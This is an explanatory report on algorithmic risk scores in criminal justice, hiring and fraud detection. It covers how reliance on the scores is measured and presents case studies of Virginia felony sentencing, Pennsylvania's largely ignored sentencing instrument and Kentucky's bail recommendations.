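# How judges, recruiters and fraud investigators use algorithmic risk scores

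## What a risk score is and how its effect on a decision is measured

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person or firm is to have a given outcome. A fixed procedure computes it from recorded facts. Courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. Employers use them to estimate whether an applicant will do a job well, and tax and benefit agencies use them to estimate whether a firm or claimant is cheating. In many of these settings, an official sees the score before making the decision and can decide against it. Risk scoring predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976.

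Many of the tools are also simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. A typical court tool is a checklist on which a clerk answers a dozen questions and adds up the points. More advanced tools use a learned model, in which a computer program searches past cases for the formula that best predicts the outcome. That formula can be too complicated to work out by hand. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most of the tools rest on older statistical methods. They found only one learned model in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

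### From recorded facts to an outcome

For example, the checklist that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013 scored defendants on twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and prior misdemeanour convictions added two. A total of 14 or more put the defendant in the "high risk" category, so 14 was a cutoff, the score at which the label or the recommended action changes. A recommendation is an action attached to a score, such as "release without money bail" for everyone below 14. The judge then decides, and the outcome is whether a released defendant comes back to court.

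An employer might start with an online test. Software turns the answers into a score out of 100, and the firm advises its managers to hire from the applicants who score above 70. A manager interviews those applicants and picks one, and the firm later sees how long that person stays. A tax office might compare each firm's declared sales with the purchases its customers report, rank the firms by the size of the gap, and recommend an audit for the top 5%. An inspector chooses which of those firms to visit and finds out whether they have unpaid tax.

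The cutoff for "high risk" cannot be derived from the data alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk, and treat the answer as a value judgment. A lower cutoff produces more false positives, people who are flagged but do not go on to offend, while a higher one misses more of those who do. Two courts using the same score with different cutoffs could therefore give their judges opposite recommendations about the same defendant.

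The scores are moderately accurate. Accuracy is often measured by the "area under the curve", which is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to have the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. The outcome data are imperfect, because studies usually count rearrests or convictions, and many crimes never lead to either.

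These tools are imperfect enough that officials could, in principle, do much better. Their main advantage is private information, meaning relevant facts that they have and the algorithm lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples from court; a recruiter may learn in an interview why an applicant left three jobs in a year. Officials may also pursue aims that the score leaves out. A sentence is supposed to punish and deter as well as to prevent the next crime. A judge may also agree with the forecast and still show mercy to a defendant with a sick child, and a researcher would be wrong to count that decision as a bad prediction.

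The same freedom exposes the decision to everything else that sways people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the algorithm's prediction as a function of the recorded facts alone, f(X), and the official's as g(X, U, ε), where U is private information and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a cue that predicts little, like a defendant's demeanour. The official has to separate U from ε without help, and Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues concluded in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. Bias against a group can affect the decision in the same way. An inattentive official, by contrast, may never look for the private information that justified having an official at all.

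### Overrides, over-reliance and under-reliance

An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. The override rate, or its complement, the agreement rate, does not measure whether officials rely on a score too much or too little, though it is tempting to use it that way because overrides are easy to count.

Over-reliance means following a score when the official could have known it was wrong. Under-reliance means departing from a score when it was right and the official had no good reason to depart. Researchers often use simpler definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, equates over-reliance with accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance with rejecting correct advice. These definitions judge a decision by how it turned out, even if the official could not have foreseen the outcome. Suppose that 10 of 100 defendants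 with low scores miss their court date, and that nothing in the file or the hearing distinguishes them from the rest. Under the simpler definition, a judge who releases all 100 has over-relied on the score ten times, despite having done nothing unreasonable.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition for related reasons. They compare a real decision-maker with an ideal one who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They say a person over-relies if she sides with the algorithm more often than the ideal decision-maker would when the algorithm and her own judgment differ. They also distinguish the loss caused by following the algorithm too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

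Suppose a score is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an official overrides it in 10. Because each case has only two possible answers, every override either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with an error.

| Overrides that correct an error | Overrides that create an error | Errors of the score left in place | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
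| 8 | 2 | 12 | 86 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 78 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 74 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 70 |

The rate of agreement is 90% in every row. An official who corrects eight errors and creates two raises the number of correct decisions from 80 to 86, while one who corrects two and creates eight lowers it to 74. An official who chose the ten cases to override at random would also average 74, because the score is right in four-fifths of cases. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If A is the share of recommendations followed and p is the share that are right, the expected share of correct decisions under random overriding is A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p), which here is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

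In the row with 78 right decisions, four of the ten overrides are correct. That is twice what chance would give, so this official can tell good recommendations from bad ones to some degree, but still makes the decisions worse. Overrides improve decisions overall only when more than half of them are correct, which is harder to achieve with a better score because there are fewer errors to find.

The same official can show both over-reliance and under-reliance. The official with 86 right decisions followed 12 wrong recommendations and rejected two right ones. Some of the 12 may be over-reliance, and both rejections may be under-reliance, depending on what the official could have known.

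Agreement can also mislead because an official might have made the same 90 decisions without seeing the score, in which case the score had no effect on them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that experiments cannot show reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice. Measuring a score's effect therefore requires some evidence of what officials decide without it.

### Selective labels

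The table assumes we know which 80 recommendations were right, but in practice nobody does. A court only learns whether a defendant would come back if the judge releases them. Past decisions therefore determine which outcomes anyone observes. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem.

In a hypothetical example, a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 70 and detains 30. Of the 70 released, 14 miss their court date. A researcher wants to know whether an algorithm that also released 70 would have done better. The algorithm would release 60 of the same people, of whom 9 missed court, and 10 people the judge detained. Because those 10 were in jail, the researcher can't observe whether they would have appeared if released. The algorithm's total would be 9 missed court dates if all 10 had appeared and 19 if none had, compared with the judge's 14.

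One way to estimate the missing outcomes is to assume that the ten detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. If two in ten of those missed court, the algorithm's total is 11, and it does better than the judge. But perhaps the judge detained these ten because of something they said in the hearing. Six of them might then have missed court if released, which would make the total 15, and the judge would do better. The recorded data can't show which assumption is right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats such private information as a further complication, and derives ranges for an algorithm's performance in that case because exact values can't be determined.

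*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem arises wherever a decision screens people in or out. An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. In tax, information is missing after lenient decisions, because an office learns little about the firms it leaves alone. The missing information affects officials as well as researchers. McKay notes that a judge's mistakes are visible only after a lenient choice goes wrong, and that this may push decision-makers towards harshness.

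### Four research designs

Researchers have four main ways of getting round these difficulties, and the studies in later sections each use at least one.

One way to measure the effect of a label or recommendation is to compare cases just either side of a cutoff. If the cutoff falls between 13 and 14 points, defendants with those scores are nearly alike but get different labels or recommendations. If judges detain defendants with 14 points much more often than those with 13, and there is no similar jump between 12 and 13, the label or recommendation is the likely cause. The comparison isolates this effect very well, but we can learn little from it about defendants with 3 points or 22, and it is unreliable if whoever fills in the form can adjust scores to move people across the cutoff.

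A comparison of decisions before and after a policy covers every kind of case, but other things also change in the same months. Crime may rise, a jail may fill up, or a new chief judge may arrive. Researchers can guard against this by following a second group that the policy did not affect and subtracting any change in that group from the change in the first.

Some courthouses assign cases to judges at random. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, so differences in their decisions reflect the judges rather than the defendants. Random assignment also helps with selective labels, and Lakkaraju and colleagues used it to build a method called contraction. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a colleague releases 70. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and hypothetically detains the 20 with the highest risk scores.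 The researcher can then compare the outcomes of the remaining 70 with those of the 70 released by the stricter judge. The method provides no outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains, so researchers still have to make assumptions about them.

The last design is a randomised trial, in which the official sees the score only in randomly chosen cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a trial can measure a change in the number of mistakes even though nobody can count the mistakes. Suppose judges without the score detain 30 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those they release miss court. Judges with the score detain 25 of another 100, and 15 of those they release miss court. If 30 defendants in each group would have missed court if released, the judges without the score made 28 mistakes (14 wrong releases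 and 14 needless detentions) and the judges with it made 25. If the true figure is 20 in each group, the totals are 38 and 35. The unknown figure changes both totals by the same amount, so the difference remains three.

That result treats a needless detention and a wrong release as equally bad, though researchers can weight them differently. It also requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision, which fails if a judge tells a defendant about the score and this changes the defendant's behavior. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) states a further assumption, that what happens in one case does not depend on the decisions in others. A trial with a judge in every case can give only a range for the effect of replacing the judge with the algorithm, for the same reason as in the example of the ten jailed defendants.

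### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Two findings from laboratory psychology dominate discussion of how people treat automated advice, and they point in opposite directions.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Much of the early work on it concerned aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to. Some had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who watched the gauges without an aid. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. The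 group with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the group without it.

A student tracking a moving target with a joystick has seconds to react and little reason to care, whereas a judge or a tax inspector has a file to read, a person to question and a reputation to protect. The mechanism behind over-reliance may still carry over. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey) gives attention a central role, and a crowded docket strains attention too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of over-reliance in the court studies they reviewed, mainly because judges override scores often and the influence of scores has faded over time in one state. But judges who override often could still follow the score in the cases where it is wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes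 the research on modern AI at work as still limited.

Algorithm aversion is the preference for a human forecaster over a better statistical one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) to describe the results of five experiments. In the first, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. Across the experiments, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had just seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people forgive a mistake by a person more readily than the same mistake by a model.

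The participants were students and online workers who had to use the model for every forecast or for none, whereas officials with discretion can choose when to follow a score. That difference probably matters, because Dietvorst and colleagues later found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. The participants also learned the true answer each time. A judge hears about released defendants who commit crimes, but never learns whether a detained defendant would have committed one.

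## Felony sentencing in Virginia, and the Pennsylvania judges who ignored their tool

Virginia's courts began using a risk score in felony sentencing statewide in 2002. The score came from a points-based checklist, and judges could depart from the sentence it recommended. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but that neither incarceration nor reoffending detectably fell.

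### Virginia's two checklists

In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole, required prisoners to serve at least 85% of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crime. The state's prisons could not hold everyone under the new rules. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article on the history of the policy, the legislature turned to risk scoring so that fewer nonviolent offenders would take up prison beds. It asked the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to examine whether 25% of nonviolent felony offenders could safely receive punishments other than prison. *Risk Assessment*, a guide to the risk checklist, explains that the commission took this to mean 25% of those who would otherwise be locked up.

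The commission's staff studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find which recorded facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years of return to the community. The resulting checklist, described in a working paper by Stevenson and Doleac (2019), gave points for the type of offence, additional offences, age, gender, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, prior felony convictions and prior adult incarcerations. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous incarcerations added only nine.

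The commission set the cutoff so that the 25% of offenders with the lowest scores would fall below it. For anyone below it, the probation officer or prosecutor who filled in the form ticked a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. If the state's sentencing guidelines called for prison, which means more than 12 months, the alternative was probation or a shorter term in jail. If they called for jail, the alternative was probation or another sentence outside jail. Stevenson and Doleac call both diversion. For defendants above the cutoff, the box stayed blank and the guidelines applied as before.

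The checklist covered drug, larceny and fraud cases in which the guidelines called for jail or prison and the defendant had no violent conviction. Judges had to give a written reason for departing from the guidelines. But diverting a low-scoring defendant and choosing a sentence from the usual range both counted as following them, so a judge could reject a recommendation to divert without explaining why.

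Virginia had introduced a separate checklist for sex offences a year earlier, with the opposite purpose. The top of the recommended sentencing range rose by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on which of three cutoffs the score reached. A low score did not lower the range.

### Sentences and reoffending after 2002

Stevenson and Doleac used the commission's records of every felony sentence in the state. Their main sample runs from July 2000 to June 2004, two years before and after the nonviolent checklist's launch, and leaves out the areas that had already piloted an earlier version. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article gives many of the estimates, which are based on about 64,700 cases, about 24,000 of them eligible for scoring.

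Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants on either side of the cutoff. Among 9,404 defendants scored in the first two years, those just above the cutoff received sentences about 1.75 months longer than those just below it, when the average sentence was 10.7 months. In the working paper, they were also 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison. The researchers found no jump at the cutoff in age, race, criminal record or type of offence, and so no sign that prosecutors had adjusted scores, which makes the ticked box the likely cause of the differences in sentencing.

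The second comparison included defendants far from the cutoff. Nobody had a score before 2002, so Stevenson and Doleac predicted one for each eligible defendant from facts such as age, offence and criminal record. Sentences followed predicted risk more closely once judges could see the real scores. The increase in sentence length for each step up in predicted risk was about a quarter larger than before. In the working paper, sentences rose by about 10% for the highest-scoring fifth of defendants and fell by about 7% for the lowest-scoring fifth.

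To measure the net effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change among eligible defendants with the change among other felony defendants over the same years. Relative to the others, eligible defendants became 1.0 percentage point more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences became about 4% longer. They also became 0.8 points more likely to be convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing. Chance could explain any of these changes, but the margins of error rule out a fall in incarceration of more than about 0.7 points and a fall in reoffending of more than about 0.3 points. When the three years are counted from release instead, reoffending rose by 1.6 points, which chance does not easily explain.

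The score changed who went to jail or prison but not how many people did. Judges became more lenient with low-scoring defendants, but they also reacted to the blank box on high-scoring defendants' forms by becoming less lenient with them, which offset the effect. The form never recommended a harsher sentence for high scores. Judges followed the diversion recommendation in only 44% of the cases that carried it.

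The checklist for sex offences could only raise the recommended range, but the working paper reports that after its launch people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and received sentences about 24% shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them something to point to if someone they had treated leniently committed another crime. This may explain the leniency, though the evidence is mostly what judges said. Stevenson and Doleac's 2023 paper, *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, reports that sentences for sexual assault, by contrast, rose sharply. For that offence, the score was also used to calculate the guidelines sentence itself, which could account for some of the difference.

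Judges differed in how much they considered the score. The working paper cites a statewide survey in which half of the judges said they always or almost always considered it. One who did not told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." Stevenson and Doleac measured the jump at the cutoff for each judge and repeated their analysis on the half with the larger jumps. Incarceration and reoffending did not fall among these judges either. The comparison is rough, because a judge can show a large jump by luck and responsive judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

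Judges also responded less to the score over time. The jump at the cutoff was largest in the first two years. The share of low-scoring defendants judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017, although the state had revised the checklist in 2013, removing employment and marital status. Judges may have tried the score and found it uninformative, or the effects of training and novelty may have worn off.

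In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported a statistically significant rise of about one percentage point in reoffending. The comparable estimate in the published article is slightly smaller and no longer significant. They had also found weak signs that defendants faced fewer new charges after five to seven years, but these do not appear in the later estimates. The published article focuses on the nonviolent checklist, and its abstract puts more emphasis on the incarceration that judges could have avoided by following the recommendations.

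### Youth, predicted risk and blame

Stevenson and Doleac then looked at which defendants received more or less leniency than their scores suggested. They compared people with the same score and guidelines sentence, and allowed for differences between judges. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants did. Women's sentences were about 12% shorter than men's, and unemployed defendants' sentences were about 7% shorter than employed defendants'. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer.

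The judges' leniency towards young people works against the checklist, which treats youth as one of the strongest signs of future crime. In the working paper, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score. The gap appeared both below the cutoff, where judges diverted 44% of all defendants, and above it, where they diverted 16%.

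One explanation is that judges underestimated the risk. A 20-year-old with a short record and a worried parent in the courtroom may seem unlikely to reoffend, and a judge may not realise how often people of that age do. If this explanation is right, judges who overrode the score relied on it too little, and trusting it more would prevent some crimes.

The other explanation is that judges understood the risk but were lenient because they considered young defendants less to blame. Punishment is partly a response to blame, and many people think a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same theft, because young people are more impulsive and more easily led. The law often reflects this view. Every American state has a separate justice system for minors, and several have special rules for young adults. A score that predicts reconviction doesn't measure blame, so a judge who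 gives weight to blame will depart from the score even when the forecast is right.

Stevenson had examined this conflict with the law professor Christopher Slobogin in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*. Youth lessens blame but raises risk, so it is a reason for both a lighter sentence and a heavier one. A judge who knows a defendant's age can weigh the two, but one who sees only the label "high risk" may not know that much of the score comes from age. That judge may take the label as a sign of bad character and so punish the defendant more for being young, when youth ought also to reduce the punishment.

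Stevenson and Doleac favour the second explanation, citing the long tradition of leniency towards the young. To test whether judges were acting on better information about risk, they built their own risk score from a wider set of recorded facts. In the working paper, this score did not help to predict when judges would depart from the official one. The test is limited because a score built from court records cannot capture what a judge learns at a hearing. Sentencing data also do not show how risky a judge believed a defendant to be. Judges' belief that young people are less to blame is the more plausible explanation for most of the leniency, but some judges may also have misjudged the risk.

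If that is right, studies that evaluate officials by reoffending alone will overstate how many mistakes those officials make. Stevenson and Doleac raise this objection to Kleinberg and colleagues' estimate that replacing judges' pretrial detention decisions with an algorithm's could cut crime substantially. The objection is weaker there because pretrial detention is meant to prevent harm, not to punish, although a judge may dislike jailing teenagers whatever the legal purpose.

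Incarceration failed to fall because judges did not divert 56% of low-scoring defendants and treated people whose box was blank more harshly. Leniency towards young people does not explain it, because diverting a high-scoring 20-year-old sends one fewer person to jail. The leniency matters more for reoffending, since it kept many of the people with the highest predicted risk out of jail.

The checklist was also a weak predictor of reoffending. Its area under the curve was 0.58, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Stevenson and Doleac's own machine-learning model used many more facts but reached only 0.59. They attribute the low figures partly to the similarity of the defendants, since the checklist covered only nonviolent offences that already called for jail or prison. In the working paper, among defendants who received no jail or prison time, the tenth with the highest scores reoffended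 about 14 percentage points more often than the tenth with the lowest.

By a rough calculation, such a score could prevent little crime at the rate judges used it. Suppose that for every 100 defendants, it led judges to free six people and lock up six others whose chance of reconviction was 7 percentage points higher. That would prevent about 0.4 convictions per 100 defendants, too few for the study to detect reliably. The lack of a measurable fall in crime is therefore weak evidence about how good judges' overrides were.

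### What strict adherence would have done

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the checklist. "Following" it can mean several things, because the form recommended diversion without specifying a sentence and recommended nothing new for people above the cutoff. The table shows four versions from the appendix. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of defendants incarcerated. The last two columns show how much better or worse each group fared than other defendants.

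| Simulated rule | All eligible defendants | Under 23, relative to older | Black, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody below the cutoff goes to jail or prison | −19.3 | +12.1 | +3.4 |
| Below the cutoff, no incarceration where the guidelines say jail, and 12 months in jail where they say prison | −7.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 |
| As in the row above, with an average sentence for everyone above the cutoff | +4.7 | +11.4 | −2.3 |
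| No incarceration below the cutoff, and an average sentence for everyone above it | −7.3 | +15.8 | +1.2 |

The "average sentence" is the mean sentence judges actually gave to people with the same score and guidelines recommendation. That mean is rarely zero, so under these rules nearly everyone above the cutoff serves some time in jail or prison, which probably explains the increase in the third row. Sentences became shorter on average under all four rules.

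The benefit is clearest in the first row, where incarceration falls by 19 points. The checklist's actual launch did not reduce incarceration. The main drawback is for young defendants, who gain least from a rule that rewards low scores. Introducing the checklist had raised their incarceration rate by 4 to 5 points relative to older defendants, and strict adherence would have raised it by 8 to 16. Under the first rule, nobody serves longer than the judge ordered, so young defendants do worse only relative to older ones. Under the last two, many of them would also lose the leniency that judges had shown them.

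Strict adherence might also have led to more crime. In the working paper, defendants just above the cutoff were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than those just below it, which suggests that incarceration prevented some offences. The estimate looks too large, since the cutoff led to the incarceration of only about six more people in every 100, though longer sentences for others could explain part of the effect. It is for a legislature to decide whether incarcerating 19 fewer people out of every 100 would be worth some additional crime. Virginia's legislature had partly answered that question when it asked for diversion "with due regard for public safety".

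### Race

Many of the checklist's questions were related to race, though none asked about it. In the working paper, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classed as low risk than Black defendants with the same guidelines sentence. Prior incarceration accounted for the largest part of the gap, followed by employment, gender and marital status. A person can be unemployed or unmarried without having done anything wrong, and these two items have drawn much of the criticism of such tools.

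Even so, the launch did not detectably widen the racial gap in sentences across the state. Judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before they had a score, so a tool that also disadvantaged Black defendants did not necessarily widen the gap. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an increase of around 12% in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among the more responsive judges in the working paper, that increase was about 17%. This result should raise concern, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a group selected by a rough method.

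A revised abstract of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants than for Black ones. A separate study by a Tulane University researcher reached a similar conclusion from more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. The university's press release, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), calls the tool "artificial intelligence", although it was a points-based checklist. According to the release, the low-risk recommendation raised the likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. These figures are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no net change, because they describe people who received the recommendation and leave out those who fared worse because they did not receive it.

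The racial difference in treatment is harder to defend than the leniency towards the young. Stevenson and Doleac found that Black defendants still received longer sentences when the analysis accounted for the official score, the guidelines sentence, the judge and a second risk score that included race as a predictor. Predicted risk therefore does not explain the longer sentences, and race is not a measure of blame. Judges used the same discretion to soften the checklist's effect on young defendants and to treat Black defendants more harshly than their scores implied.

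The scores may be distorted. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, studied COMPAS, a commercial tool used in many American courts. They argue that arrest records exaggerate racial differences in offending, so a tool that predicts arrests well can still be wrong about who commits crimes. Virginia's checklist predicted convictions, which depend less directly on the police but still begin with an arrest.

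### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool

Virginia's judges gave their score some attention, but the philosopher of science Dasha Pruss (2023) found judges in Pennsylvania who almost completely ignored theirs. For *Ghosting the Machine*, she interviewed judges and other court officials about the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state's courts have had since July 2020. Like Virginia's tool, it is a checklist, and it is separate from the learned model at Pennsylvania's parole board.

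The instrument adds up points for age, gender, number of prior convictions, type of offence and juvenile record, to a maximum of 18. A defendant under 21 receives five points for age, and a defendant over 49 receives none. The total puts the defendant in a low, typical or high category for the risk of reconviction within three years of release, but the judge does not see the category. The sentencing form shows "Additional Information" for both low-risk and high-risk defendants, and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" is a recommendation to order a pre-sentence investigation, a report on the defendant's background that can help a judge decide whether a punishment other than prison would be suitable.

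This indirect design came out of a long dispute. In 2010 the legislature ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to create a tool. The commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) was its fifth proposal. Over 100 people and organisations gave testimony between 2017 and 2019, most of it hostile, and many warned that the tool would reinforce racial bias. In response, the commission switched from predicting rearrest to predicting reconviction and removed the risk scores and charts that an earlier version would have shown to judges. These changes met some of the objections but left judges with very little information.

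Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and current and former commission staff. She gives the total as 23, although the groups she lists add up to 22. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember it ever affecting their decision to order a report.

Judges most often ignored the tool because they did not find it useful. They already had settled habits about ordering reports. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases, and others almost never. Nearly half thought the reports themselves were unhelpful, many because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more to prepare, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail waiting for a short sentence.

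Many judges barely knew about the instrument. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form, and one who did not believe the county used such a tool phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

Some judges also objected to risk scores in general. About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, while others mentioned racial bias or said that experienced judges did not need help. One said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Most judges said that the general risk of reoffending was not central to their sentencing, except in sex crimes. They cared more about whether a person was working, using drugs or moving towards violence. This gives some support to the view that Virginia's judges, too, had aims other than preventing reconviction.

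Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms was not the main reason the judges ignored the tool. A small majority of them supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process. Even the strongest supporters ignored this instrument, partly because some already received a more detailed assessment from their county's probation department. Participants in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues lost confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes, but most of the Pennsylvania judges had never looked at their tool closely enough to notice any.

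Interviews are good for discovering reasons like these, which sentencing records would not show. A researcher with only the records might have concluded that judges had considered the recommendations and rejected them, when several did not know where to find them. Interviews are much less suited to measuring how common each reason is. Pruss approached 86 judges, and 17% agreed to take part. She expects that these judges were more interested in risk assessment than most, which would make their neglect of the tool stronger evidence that judges generally ignore it. Judges may also be unaware of what influences them, or reluctant to admit that a label on a form changed their minds.

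Both the interviews and the commission's own early analysis support the main finding. The analysis found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports after the launch. Pruss, who discloses that she has campaigned against such technology, goes further and argues that courts should abandon risk assessment because it consumes resources and achieves little. Her evidence supports that conclusion for this instrument, but gives weaker support for abandoning tools that give judges a clear recommendation about the sentence itself, since Virginia's did change sentences.

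Pennsylvania has kept the instrument. In 2026, state law still required the commission to adopt one (Pennsylvania Statutes, *Adoption of risk assessment instrument*). Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, current to November 2024, courts "shall use" it to identify cases in which more information would help. The commission's *Reports and Publications* list includes a revalidation of the tool, a new check of how well it predicts. Better predictions would not address the judges' main complaint, that the tool recommended a report they either already ordered or did not want.

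## Bail in Kentucky: the effect of adding a recommendation to a score

Virginia's judges received a risk score and a recommendation at the same time, so studies of that reform cannot easily separate their effects on sentences. Kentucky's judges already had risk scores for bail decisions when the state legislature added a recommendation in June 2011. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this sequence to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone. The recommendation increased releases without money bail by 30% to 40% among defendants near the cutoff, although the forecast of their behaviour had not changed.

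### What a bail judge decides

A bail decision sets the conditions on which a person can leave jail between arrest and trial. The judge may release the defendant without payment or require money first, and a defendant who can't pay stays in jail. Unlike a sentence, bail should not punish the defendant, who has not been convicted. The judge is supposed to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and protect the public. The judge therefore mainly has to predict whether the defendant will return to court and whether the police will arrest them again before the trial.

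McKay describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The man could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Defendants can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

Kentucky's judges usually decide bail by phone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a court employee called a pretrial officer calls the judge and describes the charges and the alleged incident. The defendant is not on the line, no prosecutor has reviewed the case, and the judge decides within minutes. These judges have much less private information than judges who question defendants in a courtroom.

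From March 2011 to June 2013, the period Albright studied, the pretrial officer also filled in the twelve-question checklist described earlier. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer told the judge the category but not the number of points.

### The June 2011 reform

Kentucky's jails and prisons had filled up over the previous decade, so the legislature passed House Bill 463 to reduce the number of people in them. The law, which took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended release without money bail for every low-risk or moderate-risk defendant and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the pretrial officer a reason as brief as "flight risk". The checklist and its categories stayed the same.

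A score ranks defendants by risk, but it does not determine how many of them a judge should release. Before the reform, judges released 32% of defendants without money bail. The reform recommended such release for about 90% of defendants. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature's choice of 14 reflected a policy of releasing many more defendants.

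### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright first compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, who received no recommendation before or after the law. The data covered about 131,000 cases. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences to keep the mix of defendants stable.

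Before the reform, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of roughly half. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13. For defendants with a score of 0, it rose by 14.8 percentage points from a starting rate of 60%, and for those with a score of 13, it rose by 10.1 percentage points from 18%.

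The second comparison used defendants near the cutoff. From June 2011, people with 13 points received the recommendation and those with 14 did not. People with 13 points also had the label "moderate" instead of "high", and were less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright measured the gap in judges' decisions at the cutoff before and after the law took effect, and subtracted one gap from the other. The table gives the results in percentage points, along with those for the boundary between low and moderate risk.

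| Boundary | What differs across it | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 points | Label, and after the law the recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| 5 and 6 points | Label only | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Among defendants with a score of 14, judges released 16% without money bail, so a change of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%. Some of that increase may be due to the risk category, however, because the law also required judges to consider it, which had been optional. Any judge who had ignored the category before would now have been responding to both it and the recommendation.

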